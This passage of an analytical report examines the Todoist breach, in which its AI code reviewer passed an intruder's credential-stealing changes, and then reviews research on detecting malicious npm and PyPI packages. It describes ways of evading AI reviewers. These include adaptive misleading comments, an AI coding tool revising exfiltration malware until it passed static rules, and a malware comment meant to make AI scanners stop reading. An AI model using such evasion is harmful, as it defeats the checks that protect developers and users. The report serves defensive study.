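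Much smaller groups lost more sensitive information. The intruder took access tokens belonging to about 0.003% of users and searched the tasks and comments of about 0.001% for keys and other secrets. The intruder also used Todoist's Outlook add-in to read the subjects, senders and opening lines of emails for a similar share of users.

### The company's reviewer

Todoist's engineers had described their AI reviewer, Doistbot, less than three weeks before the breach. In *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, Prasad (2026) explains that the number of pull requests was growing by more than 10% a month in the summer of 2025, and that engineers couldn't review them fast enough. By November 2026, Doistbot was doing about 4,500 reviews a month at an average cost of under $2 each, which Prasad puts at about a tenth of the price of comparable products from the leading AI companies.

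Doistbot started in August 2025 as an experiment by the Android team. Google's Gemini received the changed lines and a prompt describing the team's conventions, architecture and good practice. In one early comment, Doistbot pointed out that the same function appeared in two places. In another, it pointed out that a screen still showed a placeholder instead of the name of the user's workspace.

Other teams could soon add the reviewer to their own projects, with guidance specific to each one. Todoist then turned it into an app that worked across projects without any setup, but this version had access only to the changed lines. It couldn't open other files or trace a function through the program, so its reviews got worse. The engineers later rebuilt it as an agent. They moved it to Pi, an existing coding agent, introduced reviews with more than one focus, and cut costs by using open models and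 routing work among different models.

Doistbot was almost certainly the reviewer in the breach, although no public account names it. *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reviewer as Todoist's own system, built on Pi and using several models. That matches Prasad's description of Doistbot, and a company of this size is unlikely to run two such systems.

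### The chief executive's account

Amir Salihefendić, Todoist's chief executive, discussed the reviewer in posts on X on 28 and 29 November. The details come from Faisal's article on Paktechstan, a small technology news site, so they are less certain than the timeline. The article dates Todoist's report to 26 November, two days after it first appeared, but its account of the intrusion otherwise agrees with Lazzaroni's.

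According to Faisal, Salihefendić wrote that the reviewer had handled the intruder's changes "like completely normal PRs" and that a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He blamed the instructions, saying the team "didn't have enough guardrails" telling the reviewer to look for data exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of a system. The team added a check for exfiltration on 24 November at 21:27 Central European Time, about 27 hours after the monitoring software had detected the intruder.

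The next day, Salihefendić added that the reviewer wasn't the root of the problem, because the intruder had first hacked a developer and the pull requests came from that person's trusted account. He also said that the improved reviewer now detects attempts to steal data, but that models won't do this "out of the box".

The admission is embarrassing for the company, which makes it more believable. His explanation is also convenient, because a missing instruction is much easier to fix than a model with poor judgement.

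Nothing public suggests that the intruder used AI to polish the code, resubmitted it after a rejection, or tried to manipulate the reviewer with misleading comments or hidden instructions. Todoist hasn't published the pull requests, so outsiders can't check. On the available evidence, the breach shows malicious code passing an AI review, but it doesn't show that earlier rounds of improvement helped the code pass. The first version may already have looked ordinary enough to pass.

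### A trusted account

The intruder first obtained a stolen credential, which let them propose changes to Todoist's private code. How they got it is still unknown, but Salihefendić's leading theory is that someone compromised an employee's device. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Todoist confirms data breach*, reports that an employee lost the credentials, but Todoist has said nothing that definite.

The password manager company 1Password had a similar break-in that month (1Password, 2026). It began investigating on 19 November after signs that an intruder had got into an employee's GitHub account. The intruder used the account to add malicious code to the company's internal services, and that code downloaded customers' names and email addresses. The break-in did not affect the passwords that customers store with the company. The case shows how much harm an intruder can do with one developer's account,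 though it isn't evidence about AI reviewers.

The Todoist intruder's trusted account would also have defeated the author checks that Vercel, Meta and PyTorch rely on. It is unclear whether the account influenced the reviewer's verdict, because nobody has said whether Doistbot considers who wrote a change. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, comments implying that an expert had written the code had little effect on verdicts. The account may only have let the intruder submit code that the reviewer would have passed from anyone.

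### Missing instructions or poor judgement

Salihefendić's explanation is incomplete. Few companies give junior developers written instructions to watch for stolen credentials, so if a junior developer would have noticed the theft anyway, the missing instruction can't be the whole reason the reviewer didn't.

The reviewer could have failed in two ways. It may have noticed that the workflows were sending credentials somewhere new but not considered this part of its job, since its instructions were about other things. Or it may not have recognised the change as suspicious. A new instruction should fix the first problem but might only partly fix the second, which could also require a better model or more information about the project. Todoist could probably tell which happened from the reviewer's logs, if it kept them, but it hasn't published any.

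This kind of theft is hard to spot in workflows, because honest ones also handle credentials and contact outside services. For example, in 2025 Doistbot itself ran as a workflow that received a key for Google's AI service and a GitHub token, and it sent the company's code to Google for review. That might alarm a stranger, but Todoist's engineers knew it was legitimate because they had set it up. A reviewer would need to know which services the company uses before it could tell a normal transfer from a theft.

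The breach is also weak evidence about any particular model. Salihefendić said the reviewer "runs on some of the best models right now", and he believed OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was one of them. But Doistbot divides its work among several models, including open ones, to save money. Nobody has said which model reviewed the intruder's changes, so it could have been a cheaper one.

### Whether an objection would have stopped the theft

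It is also unclear what would have happened if the reviewer had objected. Prasad says Doistbot is meant to complement human reviews, but there is no public account of whether a person also looked at these changes or whether the reviewer's approval counted towards a merge.

Some workflows start as soon as someone opens a pull request, as Doistbot's early versions did. If the altered workflows ran that early, they could have collected credentials before any review was finished. An objection would then have alerted people to the theft but not prevented it.

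Even an alarm could have helped a lot. The intruder took 16 hours to get from the first stolen credential to an administrator's, and Todoist noticed nothing for another 11 hours. A warning on the first day might have given staff time to cancel the credentials, provided that somebody read it on a Sunday.

Todoist has since tightened the permissions of its workflows and its employee login system. These changes may well matter more than the new check, because a workflow without access to an important credential can't leak it, even if the reviewer leaves malicious code in place.

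### What the new check can show

Telling the AI reviewer to look for data theft addresses the weakness that improvement requests could exploit, because adding error handling and tidying the code don't change where the data goes. It should also require little extra work, like the root-cause check in the October test.

The obvious way to test the new check is to run it on the intruder's pull requests. If it missed them, the team would know it had failed. Catching them would be much weaker evidence that the check works, because the team wrote it after learning what the intruder had done.

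The old reviewer should also review the same code several more times, since it might catch the theft on some runs. The value of the new check is the difference between the old and new reviewers' detection rates, and the comparison is fair only if both use the same model.

A single attack also provides very few cases. Suppose the intruder made one pull request in each of the three repositories and the new check catches all three. A check that detects only 37% of such thefts would still catch all three about one time in 20, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. This calculation treats the three as independent, which probably overstates the evidence because the same person wrote them for the same purpose.

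False alarms are easier to measure, because Doistbot reviews about 4,500 mostly honest changes every month. If it raised no false alarms in a month, the team could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 0.07% (3 ÷ 4,500).

The rate matters because real thefts are so rare. If Todoist faced one attempt a year, Doistbot would review about 54,000 changes for each attempt:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per month | False alarms per real attempt |
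|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 54 |

A company could probably afford to have someone look at 45 extra changes a month, particularly after a breach like this one. It would be harder to get people to take the next warning seriously after 540 false ones.

To find out how often the check catches thefts in general, Todoist would need test cases from people who hadn't seen the check's wording. Some should be harmless changes that resemble theft, such as adding a new backup service, because a check that flagged everything to do with credentials would do well if tested only on thefts. The testers should also be able to revise their code after seeing the reviewer's feedback. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's misleading comments became far more effective once the two could adapt them to the detector's output, and future intruders can now read that Todoist's reviewer looks for data theft. Todoist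 has not published any results of this kind.

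## Screening software packages by what they do

With its new check, Todoist instructs its reviewer to look at where data goes. Researchers who study public package collections have tried versions of that idea on thousands of malicious programs. A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can install, and two of the biggest collections are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Almost anyone can publish packages there, including malicious ones. The researchers judged whole packages or single files, not pull requests, but they used code written to do harm, unlike most of the review experiments.

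### Malicious programs that look well made

A web shell is a small script that an intruder leaves on a hacked web server to run commands there later. In *AI-Generated Webshells*, MacDonald compares web shells written by people with ones written by language models. People usually keep them short and dense, with one-letter names and no comments. The AI versions read like textbook examples, with clear function names, input checks, logging, error handling and comments that present the script as an administration tool. In MacDonald's example, the AI version is eight times as long as the human one and lets the intruder do exactly the same things.

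MacDonald writes that such scripts reliably pass a casual code review, as the improvement loop would need them to, but reports no test of this. The detection result comes from a single comparison between a human-written script and an AI version. A rule that matches exact text from the human script misses the AI version. A broader rule flags any file that receives outside input, decodes it and can run commands or code. It catches both scripts because the AI version, though tidier, still does all three. MacDonald gives no detection rate and admits that the broader rule would also flag some legitimate plugins. MacDonald also develops the scanner that uses such rules.

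Error handling can be a sign of malice, since malware often suppresses errors so that the victim sees nothing when part of it fails. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to name the suspicious features of 370 malicious packages. The models missed 81% of the cases of error suppression and 88% of the decoy functions that make a package look useful. The researchers point out that deliberate error suppression can look just like sloppy programming. Meta's RADAR reviewer counts defensive programming as a sign of safety, but these results suggest that error handling is poor evidence of either safety or malice.

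### Operations that thieves and honest programs share

Judging code by its behaviour is difficult because malicious and harmless packages can use the same operations. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors*, compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones, and traced many of the detectors' errors to this overlap. A build tool and a malicious script may both start other programs, for example, so no single operation reveals the intent.

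Combinations of behaviors reveal more than single behaviors. One simple classifier's detection rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3% when packages both collected information and sent it away. Comparing packages with known malware also helps. Two detectors used the same language model, but the one that first retrieved reports on known malware caught 49 percentage points more of the malicious packages than the one that judged the code alone. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild the weaker detector from its published description, which may account for part of the gap.

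They also found that 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique, which they attributed to npm not requiring a scan before publication. A high detection rate on such packages is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner would work against an author who keeps revising code until it passes.

### Following sensitive data out of the program

In December 2025, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, tested a way to show a model only the part of a program that handles sensitive data. The method, taint-based slicing, works as follows:

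1. The researchers list the JavaScript functions that matter for security. "Sources" bring sensitive information into the program, for example by reading the computer's settings. "Sinks" are places where it could leave or do damage, such as a network request. Some functions can be either.
2. Software turns the package into a graph that records which statements can follow each other and which values depend on which.
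3. The software searches the graph for paths along which data could travel from a source to a sink.
4. It keeps the lines on those paths, called a slice, and discards the rest.
5. A small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, scores each slice from 0 to 1. If any slice scores at least 0.8, the package counts as malicious.

Slicing shrank the median package from 3,594 tokens to 228. The slices kept 74% of the lines with sensitive functions in malicious packages but only 9% in harmless ones. Slicing should also remove logging and checks that don't touch the sensitive data, making good workmanship less likely to sway the model.

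On the 2,537 packages that produced a slice, the model detected 72.9% of the malicious ones, compared with 55.5% when it read all the code in fixed chunks. Its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 96.2%, which implies that it flagged about 4% of the harmless packages. The study's headline accuracy is 87%, but these figures imply about 83%.

The larger problem is that 44% of the malicious packages produced no slice, mostly because they disguised their code or built it while running. If those packages count as missed, the detection rate falls to about 41%. Nguyen and colleagues say that such packages need to be decoded or run in isolation first.

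A request to make code more readable might help this detector, since clear code is easier to trace than disguised code. Nobody has tested that, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a malware author who adapts to the slicing. They give no cost per package, but the model ran on two consumer graphics cards without fees to an outside provider.

### Preparing large files for a model

Many detectors skip files that are too long for their language model, which gives attackers a place to hide code. Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, describe a program, published in September, that makes JavaScript files shorter and clearer before a detector reads them. CASHEWS doesn't judge the code itself. It has four steps:

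1. **Decoding:** It reverses common disguises, such as encoded text, and repeats this until nothing changes or it reaches a limit.
2. **Separation:** Many files bundle other people's modules with the author's own code. CASHEWS splits these into units, along with any programs hidden inside pieces of text.
3. **Slicing:** It removes functions that the program can't reach, then traces backwards from sensitive operations and keeps the lines that may affect them. If the cut looks risky, it keeps the original.
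4. **Shortening:** It abbreviates very long names, texts and lists.

CASHEWS also removes comments, as some of the defences against false assurances do. If the file is still too long, the detector reads only the three units with the most sensitive operations.

In one case, a model first labeled a disguised file a probable commercial library for Google Ads. After the file was decoded, the model reported that a function presented as a license check was sending system information and license credentials to an outside address.

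The main test used 512 large files, 166 of them malicious, with three models and two prompting methods. CASHEWS cut the share of malicious files missed from 28–40% to 16–22%. False positives rose by at most 1.7 percentage points and stayed below 3%.

Much of the improvement probably came from reading more files. The detectors could read at least 98.8% of the files with CASHEWS, but only 69% to 86% without it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted every unread file as harmless because people couldn't check them all by hand. Attackers can also try to stop a scanner from reading a file that is short enough for it to process. ESET, a security company, found malware with a comment meant to make AI scanners refuse to read on, so a refusal should never count as a pass.

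CASHEWS was less useful on the full set of 4,884 files, most of which were small. The share of malicious files missed rose in three of the six combinations of model and prompting method, for example from 9.5% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna and the more elaborate method. It fell slightly in the other three. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that CASHEWS suits large files and shouldn't be used on every file.

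Preparing a large file took a median of 30 seconds, and the estimated net saving in analysis costs is about 35%. But reading files that detectors used to skip adds to the cost. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a single prompt, the cost of analyzing the 512 files rose from $6.26 to $12.07 (about two cents per file).

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues discuss how attackers might adapt to CASHEWS but didn't test it against attackers who had adapted. All four researchers have ties to Socket, a company that sells a package scanner.

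### Matching known behaviour first

PyGuard, from January 2026, compares a package with known patterns of behaviour before it asks a model for a judgement. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written by much of the team behind the npm comparison, explains where the patterns came from. The researchers ran four existing scanners on 18,137 PyPI packages and collected the real malware along with harmless code that the scanners had wrongly flagged. GPT-4.1 then translated each piece of code into a sequence of actions, such as reading a file, encoding its contents and sending them somewhere.

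A search for sequences that separated the two groups produced 304 patterns. Of these, 86 appeared only in malicious code, 192 only in harmless code, and 26 needed more context.

PyGuard translates the files of a new package in the same way. If a file matches a malicious pattern, PyGuard flags the package, even if the file also matches a harmless one. If the file matches only harmless patterns, PyGuard treats it as legitimate. If it matches no pattern, PyGuard gives the model similar files known to be malicious or harmless, and the model classifies the new file. Better names and extra comments should have little effect, because PyGuard compares the code's actions.

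In the main test, PyGuard missed 19 of 2,363 malicious packages and flagged two of 2,394 harmless ones. This probably overstates its ability, because attackers often publish the same code under many names. The 8,543 malicious packages used to create PyGuard's patterns contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code, so the test set probably included copies of code from those packages. PyGuard detected about 94% of newer malicious packages, with five false positives among roughly 1,000 harmless ones.

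The 19 missed packages all had their malicious code outside their own Python files. Eight relied on another malicious package, six fetched code from elsewhere while running, and five hid it in other types of file. Guo and colleagues treat these cases as outside PyGuard's scope.

PyGuard also did well on packages that Guo and colleagues had disguised with a standard tool, detecting 99% of the malicious ones and flagging 25 of 1,019 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 without the patterns flagged 637 of the harmless ones. But a standard tool doesn't adapt to the detector, and disguise makes code harder to read, while requested improvements usually make it easier to read. The team didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector or code that a model had improved.

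The average package took 34 seconds and cost $0.023 to check. The team also ran PyGuard on 8,249 new PyPI packages between March and June 2024. It flagged 233, and PyPI confirmed and removed 219 that were previously unknown. That run must have used a different model from the main test, which used GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 didn't come out until 2025.

### Running the program in isolation

Static analysis helped the reviewers in the October test. Dynamic analysis instead runs the code in isolation and records what it does. *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two methods on malware written by an AI coding tool.

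The tool wrote a script that packed a folder and sent it to a server. The researchers added a static rule that caught the script, and the tool produced a new version that got past the rule. They repeated this until they had seven versions, and each new one passed the static rules in place at the time. When the researchers ran the scripts, all seven read the folder, packed it and opened a network connection, and a monitoring program raised warnings for each.

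Roedig and colleagues conclude that dynamic analysis is more robust, which is plausible, but their test favored it. The coding tool could check each version against the static rules, and it never had to avoid the runtime rules. The runtime rules also specified the exact folder and network port, which a defender wouldn't normally know in advance. The test included no harmless programs, so it gives no false positive rate, and the researchers report no costs.

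The monitoring program also treated each event separately, so the researchers had to connect the file access to the network connection themselves. They leave the problem of attackers who delay, reorder or spread out their actions to future work.

Running code in isolation has other limits:

- **The program may notice.** In the npm comparison, detectors caught on average only about 52% of the packages that checked their surroundings or otherwise resisted analysis. That average includes static detectors, so it isn't a failure rate for isolation alone.
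- **The harmful part may not run.** Installation alone triggered 94.4% of the malicious packages that PyGuard found on PyPI, so a test installation would set most of them off. A web shell may do nothing until the intruder sends a command, and a program that steals passwords may find none to steal.
- **It takes time and computing power.** Nguyen and colleagues note that the cost grows with the complexity of the package, which makes it hard to test every new upload immediately.

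Even a complete record of a run can't show whether the owner of the files agreed to the transfer.

### How many alarms would be real

As with Todoist's new check, the rarity of real attacks means that even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 package in 1,000 is malicious and a detector catches 95% of malicious packages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 packages, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

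95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Catching every malicious package would barely change this figure. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. They divide the current number of packages by the number of malicious ones recorded over the years, so the estimate is rough. Among new uploads, malicious packages may be more common, since the 219 that PyGuard found in 2024 were about 1 in 38. This table applies the published error rates to the invented example and to the PyPI estimate:

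| Detector and test | Detection | False positives | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is malicious | Correct alarms if 1 in 74 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 9% | 57% |
| Taint-based slicing, with unsliced packages counted as passed | 41% | 1.3% | 3% | 30% |
| CASHEWS with DeepSeek V4 Flash and one prompt, large files | 84% | 0.9% | 9% | 56% |
| PyGuard, newer packages | 94% | 0.5% | 16% | 72% |

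The table doesn't rank the tools, because each team used different packages. The false positive rates are also uncertain, because PyGuard's is based on five mistakes and the CASHEWS rate on about three.

Models without such help can do much worse. Ryan and colleagues tested their 13 models with various prompts and settings on ten malicious and 93 harmless files. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, fewer than half of the alarms were correct, even though malicious files were far more common in the test than on PyPI. The models often flagged files for familiar operations, such as a network request, regardless of what the program used them for.

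GPT-4.1 was almost perfect in that small test, but the harmless packages were short, at most 260 lines each. In the main PyGuard test, GPT-4.1 without the patterns flagged 115 of 2,394 harmless packages, or 4.8%. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Ryan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every alarm. Checking the alarms with a second detector could reduce that work. If it had the same error rates as the invented one and its mistakes were independent, about 90 of the 95 real alarms and ten of the 999 false ones would remain, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But real detectors probably share many of their mistakes. In the npm comparison, the best combination had an F1 score of 97.0%, only slightly above the best single detector's 96.0%. Combining a good detector with one that raised many false alarms could make the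 results worse.
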